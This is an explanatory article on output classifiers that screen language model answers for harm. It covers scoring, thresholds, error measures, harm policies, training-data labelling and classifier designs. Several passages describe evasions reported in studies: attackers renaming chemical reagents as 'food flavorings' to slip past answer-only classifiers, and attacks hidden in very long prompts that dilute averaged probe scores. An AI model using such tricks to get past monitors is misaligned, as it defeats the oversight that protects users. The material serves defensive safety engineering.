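# Output classifiers for harmful language model answers: scores, the sigmoid and decision thresholds

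## What an output classifier does and how its errors are counted

An output classifier is a model that reads the text a language model has written and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that run chat assistants place one between the language model and the user so that they can stop a dangerous answer before the user has all of it. Developers also train the language model to decline harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails. A user may find a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its safeguards forbid), or the model may produce something dangerous that nobody asked for. The company's policy defines what counts as harmful. The classifier applies that policy imperfectly, so anyone who builds or buys one needs to know how often it misses harmful text and how often it flags harmless text.

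### One answer on its way through the system

Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom, and the language model's answer recommends mixing two products that together give off a poisonous gas. The output classifier takes the answer, usually along with the prompt, and computes a score z, an unbounded number that is higher the more likely the text is to be harmful. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the score into a harm probability between 0 and 1. If z = 2.2, the harm probability is 1/(1 + 0.111) = 0.90, which is above the company's threshold of 0.7, so the system intervenes. If z were 0.4, the harm probability would be 0.60, below the threshold, and the user would receive the dangerous answer.

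What happens after an answer is flagged varies, and the system may simply block it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, most flagged requests to Fable models go to a less capable Opus model, with a notice to the user, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked outright. A block can also come after part of the answer is already on the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a gentler first step for higher-risk uses. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes, and a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the answer resumes. Accounts that reach a defined level of risk may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a human one.

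A classifier can raise many false alarms if each one leads only to a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system of this kind, built for Anthropic's Claude. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more, and the final score is 0.55 times the first score plus 0.45 times the second. If the first classifier gives 3 and the second gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. The sigmoid converts this to a harm probability of 0.68, so at a threshold of 0.7 the answer goes through. When the system ran in the background on a month of live traffic, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of it and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

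### Why check the answer as well as the prompt

A prompt filter would have passed the question about the bathroom. In the opposite case, which is just as common, a user asks for help with a bomb and the model declines, so the answer is harmless despite the alarming prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives innocent-looking requests that get harmful answers as the main reason to check outputs.

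In labelled data, a prompt and its answer sometimes receive different labels. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes Meta's classifier of that name, reports that a red team (people employed to attack a system in order to test it) labelled 13,997 prompts and the answer to each. The team labelled 6,769 prompts and 7,447 answers unsafe. At least 678 unsafe answers must therefore have followed prompts labelled safe, and the true number is higher if the model refused any of the unsafe prompts. The prompts came from a collection of deliberate provocations, so these counts do not show how often this happens in everyday traffic, but they do show that a prompt's label cannot substitute for a label on its answer.

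Some requests can't be correctly labeled safe or harmful until they are answered. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5 that a general answer to a biology or cybersecurity question may be safe, while a sufficiently detailed one may help an attacker. OpenAI was explaining how it trains the model, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers, because the detail that makes an answer harmful is in the output.

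A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which makes the answer look harmless to anyone who has not seen the prompt. The researchers therefore use an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. In their tests, attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against an older pair of classifiers that read the prompt and answer separately. That is about half the rate, though two events are too few to estimate the ratio reliably.

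### Where these classifiers came from

The first tools were built to moderate what people post online. Perspective API scores comments for toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into categories such as hate and self-harm. Inan and colleagues gave four reasons such tools were poor guards for an assistant: they did not treat the user's message and the assistant's answer as different tasks, each enforced one fixed policy, customers could not retrain them, and their underlying models were small. Llama Guard, which Meta released with open weights in December 2023, was a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to label a prompt or an answer by writing "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is the probability of that first word. Other developers then released similar guard models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired a prompt classifier with an output classifier that checked the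 answer as the model wrote it. Together they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. More recent systems classify the internal activations of the model writing the answer. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer during generation, and it kept them for GPT-6 Astra.

### Counting the errors

To test a classifier, people label a set of answers by hand and compare the labels with the classifier's decisions. Here is an invented set of 1,000 answers, with the threshold at 0.7.

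| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. All the usual measures are fractions calculated from the counts in its cells. The formulas below are the standard ones, as given in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), with names adapted to output classifiers.

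| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all answers that are harmful | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Flag rate | share of all answers that the system flags | 98 / 1,000 | 9.8% |
| False alarm rate | share of harmless answers that it flags | 18 / 900 | 2.0% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful answers that it does not flag | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Recall | share of harmful answers that it flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
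| Precision | share of flagged answers that are harmful | 80 / 98 | 81.6% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.816 × 0.80 / (0.816 + 0.80) | 0.81 |

Most confusion about these numbers comes from their denominators. The same 18 false alarms are 2% of the harmless answers and 18% of the flags. Users with harmless questions care about the first figure, and reviewers who read flagged answers care about the second. Precision also falls when the base rate of harmful answers falls, even if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. Accuracy is nearly useless here. This classifier classifies 962 of 1,000 answers correctly, but one that never flagged anything would get 900 right.

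Comparisons of guard models usually use F1 as the main figure, but it deserves some suspicion. It gives precision and recall equal weight, however much harm a miss or a false alarm does, and it does not count the 882 harmless answers that passed. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures against two requirements. A measure's expected value should be best when the predicted probabilities are correct, and the measure should either be purely statistical or properly weigh the consequences of the two errors. F1 was the only measure that met neither requirement.

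Misses and false alarms seldom do equal harm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought a single serious miss in that field could be catastrophic, and it accepted a great many false alarms as a result. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests after it rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it. This is a drop in the flag rate shown in the table, and it is an improvement only if the miss rate stayed low. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring but doesn't give the miss rate.

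### Sliding the threshold

Every figure that depends on a flag belongs to one threshold. Move the threshold and the same classifier, on the same 1,000 answers, gives different ones:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 4 | 60% | 0.4% | 93.8% | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 18 | 80% | 2.0% | 81.6% | 0.81 |
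| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5.0% | 66.7% | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 135 | 95% | 15.0% | 41.3% | 0.58 |

The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead. Both curves show only what a table like this one would show with many more rows.

The area under the ROC curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Joining the four points above to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives about 0.96. For the area under the precision-recall curve, AUPRC, the baseline is the base rate, because that is the precision of a classifier that scores at random. The baseline is 0.10 here and would be 0.50 in a test set that is half harmful,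 so AUPRC figures from test sets with different base rates can't be compared directly.

Researchers disagree about which curve to prefer. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots mislead readers when positives are rare, since even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Van Calster and colleagues respond that AUROC is meant to measure only ranking, whereas AUPRC mixes ranking with the base rate and has no clear interpretation. The disagreement matters less for output classifiers than it seems. AUROC is the cleaner way to compare two candidate models on the same answers. Predicting how many flags will be mistakes requires the precision at the chosen threshold and the real base rate, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC provides.

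### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

The discussion so far has not separated three qualities. The first is ranking, which is whether harmful answers score higher than harmless ones. The second is probability calibration, which is whether, for example, about 80% of the answers given a harm probability of 0.8 are harmful. The third is whether the operator has chosen a threshold, the point at which the system acts, that suits the classifier. A classifier can do well on one of these and badly on another, as an example with six answers shows.

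| Classifier | Harm probabilities of three harmful answers | Harm probabilities of three harmless answers | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | misses all three harmful answers |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | flags everything |
| C | 0.56, 0.55, 0.54 | 0.46, 0.45, 0.44 | no errors |

Classifier A ranks the answers perfectly, but its probabilities are far too low and the threshold is useless for it. B is perfectly calibrated on this set, since half of the answers it scores 0.50 are harmful, but its scores don't separate harmful answers from harmless ones. C ranks the answers perfectly and makes no mistakes at 0.5, but its probabilities are poor because the answers it scores near 0.55 are all harmful and those near 0.45 are all harmless.

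A bad threshold or probability scale can be corrected afterwards with a little labelled data, but bad ranking usually requires changes to the model or its training data. Moving A's threshold to 0.05 makes it classify all six answers correctly, but no threshold does that for B. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate a bad probability scale with a cancer model. Dividing all of the model's probabilities by 100 leaves its AUROC unchanged, although no patient would then reach the threshold for surgery.

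In real classifiers, too, the quality of the ranking can differ from the results at one threshold. On the Llama Guard test answers, Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only 32.9% of the harmful answers, with a precision of 87.4%. The ranking was middling, since more than half of the labelled answers were harmful and random scores would have given an AUPRC of about 0.53. The service was also built for OpenAI's categories, not Meta's. But the threshold made it look considerably worse than its ranking did. AUPRC is precision averaged over all levels of recall, so even if precision had been perfect over the first 32.9% of harmful answers, it must have averaged about 0.66 over the rest to reach 0.769. A lower threshold would have caught many more harmful answers, with most of the flags still correct.

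*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse case. WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, reached an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts, but its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 34.9%. The guard models in the study were generally better calibrated on answers than on prompts. On another set of prompts, most of WildGuard's predictions had a confidence above 90%. An operator who planned to send uncertain cases to a person, say those with a harm probability between 0.3 and 0.7, would find few cases in that range, and many of the model's mistakes could lie outside it.

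## Writing the harm policy and labelling the training data

A harm probability is an estimate of how likely people are to label an answer harmful under a particular written policy. The correct probability for the same answer might be 0.9 under one policy and 0.1 under another.

Suppose a user writes about wanting to die, and the language model replies with kind, sensible support but no link to a helpline. Llama Guard's guidelines make this a violation. Inan and colleagues count any reply to a person who expresses an intent to self-harm as inappropriate unless it links to health resources, however supportive it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, S and Lenin, 2026) describes a family of open guard models from the company Astroware AI, and the policy behind them permits crisis intervention and recovery planning. A classifier that follows Llama Guard's guidelines should give the answer a high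 score, and one that follows HaloGuard's should probably give it a low one. Better calibration would not remove this difference, because the two classifiers predict different labels.

### Lists, constitutions and policies supplied at run time

The simplest policy is a fixed list of hazards. Llama Guard has six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning, which covers all crimes not included in the other five. Each has a short paragraph of guidelines, which almost entirely describes violations and includes very little about what is allowed. Meta's red team labelled 4,292 answers as criminal planning but only 96 as suicide and self-harm. A random 3:1 split would have left about 72 of those 96 for training.

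The list of harm categories is part of Llama Guard's input, so an operator can shorten it. Inan and colleagues took some harmful training examples, deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". For example, instructions for making a weapon were labelled "safe" when weapons were not on the list. This trains the model to apply the list it is given rather than a general idea of harm.

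*Constitutional Classifiers* instead used a constitution, a set of plain-language rules that covers both permitted and forbidden content. In the version for chemical weapons, forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's researchers gave these rules to a language model that had no harmlessness training, and the model wrote requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to each request. The permitted categories are meant to reduce false alarms. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later method, with a much larger set of permitted categories, reduced false alarms to about 1.74% for the same kind of weapons content. The researchers also recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training data more, so the permitted categories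 are not the only reason for the drop.

HaloGuard's constitution is far more detailed, with 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. The entry for carrying out arson lists words that appear in both harmful and harmless texts, such as "accelerant", and the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to mistake for harm, such as fire investigation. Each policy also has a risk tier that determines how much closely related content is permitted, which is little for chemical weapons and a good deal for drugs and fraud. Sangameswaran and colleagues argue that a generator given only a broad category keeps producing the same few obvious cases. This is plausible, but they report no comparison with a less detailed constitution.

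The operator can also supply the policy when the classifier runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and reasons about it before giving a label. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) build a classifier of the same name on Mistral's 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. It takes a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and an instruction on how strict to be. Its training data pairs the same text with different questions. A message that encourages someone to set a house on fire while people sleep gets the label "yes" for a question about physical violence and "no" for a question about a neighbouring category that it does not fall under.

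Guard models need specific training data to learn to follow an unfamiliar policy. On a validation set with new categories, Shieldstral's F1 was 61.1% after training on public safety datasets alone, and 84.4% after Calvi and colleagues added 4.4 million examples written to contrast similar categories. The finished model reached 91.3% on the test set, compared with 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, which is much slower because it writes out its reasoning. Editing the policy text of an ordinary guard model may therefore not change its scores to match the new policy.

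OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a harder test in which the model applied several policies at once and had to get every label right. The larger model managed this for 46.3% of texts. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than that. With five policies and independent errors, 86% accuracy on each would give about the same result. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and costly to run on everything. Supplying a policy at run time is convenient for trying out a draft, but a training set is usually still worth making when the policy is settled and traffic is heavy.

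### Making the training set

HaloGuard 2.0, an output classifier with 0.8 billion parameters, is a good example because its developers published most of the counts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a first training corpus of 478,532 answers in English.

They first took prompts from a pool of about 1.26 million generated for the earlier HaloGuard 1.0, which classifies only prompts. A language model had written those prompts from the constitution, using real user messages and benchmark training items as examples of style. Without these examples, a generator writes cleaner and more explicit requests than people do, and a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the harm.

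Several models then answered the prompts. Models with ordinary safety training gave refusals, hedged answers and partial help, while models with reduced safety training gave harmful answers. The mixture was meant to keep the classifier from relying on one model's writing style. Of the answers, 73.3% complied with the request, 19.7% refused and 7.0% partly complied and partly refused.

| Pool that the prompt came from | Answers | Share of corpus |
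|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 264,059 | 55.2% |
| Harmless requests close to a policy boundary | 180,301 | 37.7% |
| Ordinary requests | 34,172 | 7.1% |

The developers labelled each answer separately from its prompt, and 144,721 answers (30.2%) were harmful. If they had copied the prompt's label to each answer, they would have mislabelled at least 119,338 harmless answers, a quarter of the corpus. An answer that begins with a refusal but then gives the procedure counts as harmful, because the label depends only on the content.

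Labels also don't carry over from one language model to another. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had seven open models answer the same 6,000 prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, 159 drew one from exactly one model and 18 from all seven. Prompt labels matched answer labels on 50.46% of the 41,944 prompt-answer pairs, partly because the prompt labels in two of the four source datasets mark attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for harmful content. The differences between models don't depend on the prompt labels. Because of those differences, a company that replaces its language model needs new answers and labels even if it keeps its prompts.

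If arson appears only in harmful training answers, a classifier will learn to treat the subject itself as harmful. To prevent this, Lenin and colleagues included conceptual, defensive, clinical and historical treatments of dangerous subjects in the pool close to the boundary. They varied the level of detail so that the classifier could learn how much each policy allows.

Ordinary answers make up 7.1% of the corpus but nearly all of real traffic, because developers deliberately enrich training data with harmful answers. Mishra and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning worked poorly on training answers that were 3.7% harmful, and one of the remedies they tried was resampling to raise that share to 20%. A classifier trained on enriched data learns the wrong base rate, so its raw probabilities tend to be too high for live traffic until someone corrects them.

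Many developers next add altered copies of their examples. Anthropic's researchers translated and paraphrased theirs and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques. Developers have to alter harmless text in the same ways as harmful text. The training data for an early version of HaloGuard 1.0 included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, and the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless prompts too reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On a multilingual benchmark, the smaller released model still flagged 68.5% of harmless Hindi prompts, compared with 22.1% of harmless English ones. Translation can also corrupt labels without anyone noticing. In one case, the translating model refused in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data as a harmless example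 because the filter only looked for refusals in English.

The last step is to keep test items out of the training data. Removing exact duplicates misses rewritten and translated copies, so Sangameswaran and colleagues kept each prompt, its harmless counterpart and all versions of both in the same split. For a second HaloGuard 2.0 corpus, meant to correct the first, Lenin and colleagues also checked each answer against all 12,347 benchmark answers. This check guards against copying, but the benchmarks still influenced the corpus because the team chose its contents partly by studying errors on them.

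### From one label to a label for every token

A classifier that scores an answer while the model is still writing needs a label for each token (a word or piece of a word). HaloGuard derives these labels from the onset, the point where an answer first becomes harmful. For the first corpus, a judge model quoted the earliest passage that made the answer harmful, and a program located the quotation in the text. When two judges disagreed, Lenin and colleagues marked the answer contested and excluded it from training.

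Suppose the answer about cleaning a bathroom is 60 tokens long. The first 25 tokens recommend gloves and an open window, and the advice to mix the two products starts at token 26. Tokens 1 to 25 get the label 0, and tokens 26 to 60 get the label 1. Every token of a harmless answer gets the label 0. Prompt tokens get no label because the classifier uses the prompt only as context.

Training also gives extra weight to the tokens near the change, since they determine when the classifier reacts. In the first corpus, tokens within 16 positions of the onset count five times as much as the others. In this answer, those are the 33 tokens from 10 to 42, which have a combined weight of 165, while the other 27 tokens have a combined weight of 27. The tokens near the onset therefore carry about 86% of the answer's weight in training.

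*Constitutional Classifiers* instead applied the label of the complete answer to every token. All 60 tokens would get a 1, including the harmless advice about gloves. A classifier trained this way predicts whether the finished answer will be harmful, whereas HaloGuard's estimates whether the text so far is harmful. If the harmful text comes later, a score of 0.8 at token 10 could be a good prediction from the first classifier but a false alarm from HaloGuard's.

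This scheme made little difference in HaloGuard's first corpus, where 141,599 of the 144,721 harmful answers (97.8%) were harmful from the first token, because models with reduced safety training tend to start on the request at once. Only the other 3,122 gave the classifier examples of a change from harmless to harmful. In the rest, every token had the same label, so the classifier could often predict it correctly from the prompt alone. In the second corpus, about half of the harmful answers open with harmless text.

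### How far people agree on what is harmful

Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers. The two agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, but most of the pairs were plainly harmless. One person marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that they both marked 93 of the 171 pairs that at least one of them considered harmful, so they agreed on little more than half of the cases that matter for a harm classifier.

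Agreement can be lower still when the harm is subtle. *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31 for labels on answers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators agreed least about pity and erasure, and most about physical harm and stereotyping. A fifth person settled the 143 disputed cases and judged 57 of them (40%) harmful. The share among undisputed cases was 17.5%. Excluding contested answers, as HaloGuard does, avoids training on doubtful labels, but it can remove a disproportionate share of the subtly harmful answers.

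Annotators disagree for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted simple, readable models to individual annotators' labels for 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some annotators had misunderstood the task and marked an answer unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Clearer instructions and quality checks can help. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), for example, annotators read the request for context but score only the answer. Other annotators in the 2026 study thought that changing the subject was an inadequate reply to a harmful remark. The policy had left that question open, and its writers could settle it. Demographic groups also differed in ways that seemed to reflect different values. A majority vote hides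 these causes because it discards minority labels whether they come from misread instructions or considered views.

Replacing the annotators with language models does not remove the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of five models disagreed on the labels for 10% to 20% of answers about drugs and weapons. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model's labels differed from the human ones on 13.6% of a set of hate speech examples. The model marked 748 texts as hate that people had not, and missed 270 that people had marked as hate. Errors that lean one way like this shift the policy that the classifier learns, as well as adding noise.

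One advantage of language models over human annotators is that they can apply a revised policy immediately, whereas retraining people after every revision would be expensive. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which most human annotators disagreed with most models about intent. The annotators had often chosen a related category without checking the definition they were given, or reacted to alarming words without working through the rule.

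### Label errors and a target of one false alarm in a thousand

The same problems affect the benchmarks that developers use to count errors. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent benchmark errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0. They judged 66.6% to be genuine errors by the model. Wrong benchmark labels contributed to 19.4%, and differences between the benchmark's policy and their own contributed to 18.1%. The shares total more than 100% because some errors had two causes.

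An earlier audit of 1,420 apparent errors by HaloGuard 1.0 attributed 51.5% of them to wrong benchmark labels, including 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. One such miss was the prompt "Tell me a joke about men", which the benchmark labels harmful. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Sangameswaran and colleagues call the corrected figures conservative, but there is reason to doubt that. They were judging their own model against their own constitution, and they reviewed only the cases where model and benchmark disagreed, so cases that both got wrong in the same way still counted as correct. The label on the joke prompt also arguably reflects a difference of policy, which the earlier audit did not count separately.

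Training can tolerate a fair amount of disagreement over labels, but a strict decision threshold is much more sensitive to it. When annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, 27.5% of the prompts got a different binary label, yet *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that training on the new labels raised average F1 only from 0.800 to 0.811.

Say an operator has 100,000 test answers labelled harmless and wants to flag at most one in a thousand of them, or 100. Unknown to the operator, 500 of these answers are harmful. At a threshold that catches 80% of harmful answers, the classifier would correctly flag about 400 of the 500, and the measured false alarm rate would be 0.4% before a single real false alarm. To get down to 100 flags, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the classifier caught at most 100 of the 500, which is a recall of 20%.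 In general, if a share m of the answers labelled harmless are really harmful, the measured rate is

(1 − m) × true false alarm rate + m × recall,

so a target of 0.001 limits recall to 0.001/m. This assumes that the mislabelled answers are as easy to detect as other harmful ones. They are probably subtler, in which case the damage is smaller.

Even a few label errors can matter at this level. HaloGuard 1.0's smaller model had a false alarm rate of 4.3%. If 3% of those false alarms were harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless, they made up about 0.13% of the prompts labelled harmless, which is more than one in a thousand. A higher threshold would remove some of them, but a good classifier should keep flagging these prompts because they are harmful.

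Harmless answers mislabelled as harmful push the threshold down. If a tenth of the answers labelled harmful are actually harmless, an operator who requires 95% measured recall must flag at least half of those mislabelled answers to reach it.

The label errors that most distort a strict threshold are easy to find because they are among the highest-scoring answers labelled harmless. In the example, people could reread the top 1,000 of the 100,000 answers, applying the written policy without seeing the scores. They should also reread a random sample of low-scoring answers. If they correct only the high-scoring ones, every harmful answer they find will be one the classifier has already caught, so its recall will look better than it is.

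## Choosing the model that produces the score

Once the answers have labels, the developer needs a model that turns a text into the score z. The developer can ask a language model for a verdict, add a small classification layer to a language model, read the activations of the model that is writing the answer, or compare how probable the text is under each label.

### A language model asked for a verdict

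The most familiar design gives a language model the policy and the text and asks whether the text is safe. Before the model writes its verdict, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The developer takes two of these and subtracts:

z = score of "unsafe" − score of "safe"

If "unsafe" scores 4.1 and "safe" scores 1.9, z is the difference, 2.2. The other tokens don't affect z, because the ratio of two token probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gets such scores from ordinary language models by ending the input with a half-written data field called "classification", so that the next token is almost certain to be one of the two labels.

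This design needs no new architecture, and the operator can edit the policy as text, but an edit may not change the verdict. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) deleted or replaced the rule that a text was supposed to break, and detection accuracy stayed the same for every guard model they tested. Some of these models, such as Llama Guard 3, never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does receive it and cited the right clause at least 91% of the time, yet its verdict hardly changed when the researchers swapped that clause for a permissive one. The rules covered areas such as data protection and finance, so the result may not fully apply to harm policies.

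The operator also has to run a second model over the whole text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 ms per text for classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 3090 graphics card. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites a wider range for different guard models, 4 to 1,430 ms per turn. A guard that runs as a separate service also adds network time.

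### A classification head on a small model

A classifier doesn't need the ability to write words. HaloGuard 2.0 drops the part of a 0.8-billion-parameter language model that does this and puts a linear layer, the classification head, on the final hidden state h. This is the list of 1,024 numbers that the network computes at each token. The head has one set of weights w and one constant b for each label, so the score at token t is

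z_t = (w_unsafe − w_safe) · h_t + (b_unsafe − b_safe)

The head has only 2,050 adjustable numbers, but training also changes the model beneath it. Lenin and colleagues start the head at zero because the usual random starting weights produced first scores so large that training collapsed to a constant prediction.

Because h_t depends only on the prompt and the answer up to token t, one pass through the text gives a score at every token. Writing a label at every token would multiply the computation by the length of the label. On one H100 graphics card, the classifier takes 23.7 ms to advance 64 answers by one token each. Lenin and colleagues report this as 0.37 ms per token per answer, which is the computing time divided among the answers, but each score still arrives almost 24 ms after its token. A language model that writes more than about 42 tokens a second would therefore get ahead of the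 classifier. The delay for a single answer is nearly the same, 22.2 ms, although the researchers expect further engineering to shorten it.

The small size does not seem to hurt accuracy much. HaloGuard 2.0 averaged an F1 of 83.6% on six sets of answers, about the same as Qwen3Guard models five and ten times its size. Lenin and colleagues chose the decision thresholds on the same benchmarks, but choosing them on one half and testing on the other still gave 83.3%. The main drawback is that changing the policy requires new labels and more training.

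### A linear probe on the guarded model

The language model that writes the answer has already computed thousands of activations for each token. A linear probe is a logistic regression on them:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t contains the activations at token t, from one layer or from several joined end to end. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation required for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. One multiplication and one addition for each activation come to about 377 thousand operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, about 21,000 times as many. The last two rows of this table apply the same approximation to other designs.

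| Design | Operations per token, for one reading of the text |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers | 377 thousand |
| Separate classifier, 4 billion parameters | 8 billion |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8 billion parameters | 1.6 billion |
| LLaDA-Guard, 8 billion parameters, six passes | 96 billion |

The probe is this fast only if the activations are available when it runs. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, a probe added 4 ms when it shared a pass the language model was already making, and took 26 ms when it needed its own. Even at 4 ms, the probe is only 12 to 23 times faster than the separate classifiers, because collecting the activations also takes time.

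Cunningham and colleagues tested simple probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The all-layer probe beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which the researchers had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. These results also depended on a training loss designed for unfinished answers.

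However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Setting every threshold on WildChat makes the classifiers equally strict on general conversation, but it doesn't equalise their false alarm rates for chemists or biologists. An operator with many scientific users should measure the false alarm rate for that group separately before choosing a probe.

Plain probes can also fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for Google DeepMind on prompts about cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts and 70% of those that used known jailbreaks. In a very long prompt, a few harmful tokens barely change the average. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −2, the average is −1.999, almost the same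 as for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest short-term average instead cut the misses on long prompts to 1.7%, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, because there are many chances for a brief peak in a long text. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that passes the activations through a small neural network and then takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. The researchers did not test answers. Answers are usually far shorter, so the dilution should be milder.

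A probe is also specific to one language model and needs refitting when that model changes. Sadhu and colleagues tried a very quick way to refit one. They took the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating texts, using about ten labelled pairs from each source. On datasets left out of the fitting, the average AUROC was 0.728, the same as for a model based on word counts. A useful probe seems to need far more than ten pairs.

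### Comparing how well each label explains the text

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, reverse the usual question. Their classifier, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the answer would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe:

z = log p(answer | prompt, unsafe) − log p(answer | prompt, safe)

The classifier uses a masked diffusion model, a language model trained to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. It hides a random 15% of the answer's tokens, places the label "unsafe" in the input, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden tokens. It scales this sum up to the length of the full answer, then repeats the procedure with the label "safe". By default it averages three random selections of tokens for each label, which takes six passes through the model.

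If one selection hides three tokens of a 20-token answer, their log-probabilities might add up to −2.10 under "unsafe" and −2.43 under "safe". Multiplying by 20/3 scales these sums to the full answer, giving −14.0 and −16.2, so their difference z is 2.2. If the two labels are equally common, the harm probability is the sigmoid of z, by Bayes' rule.

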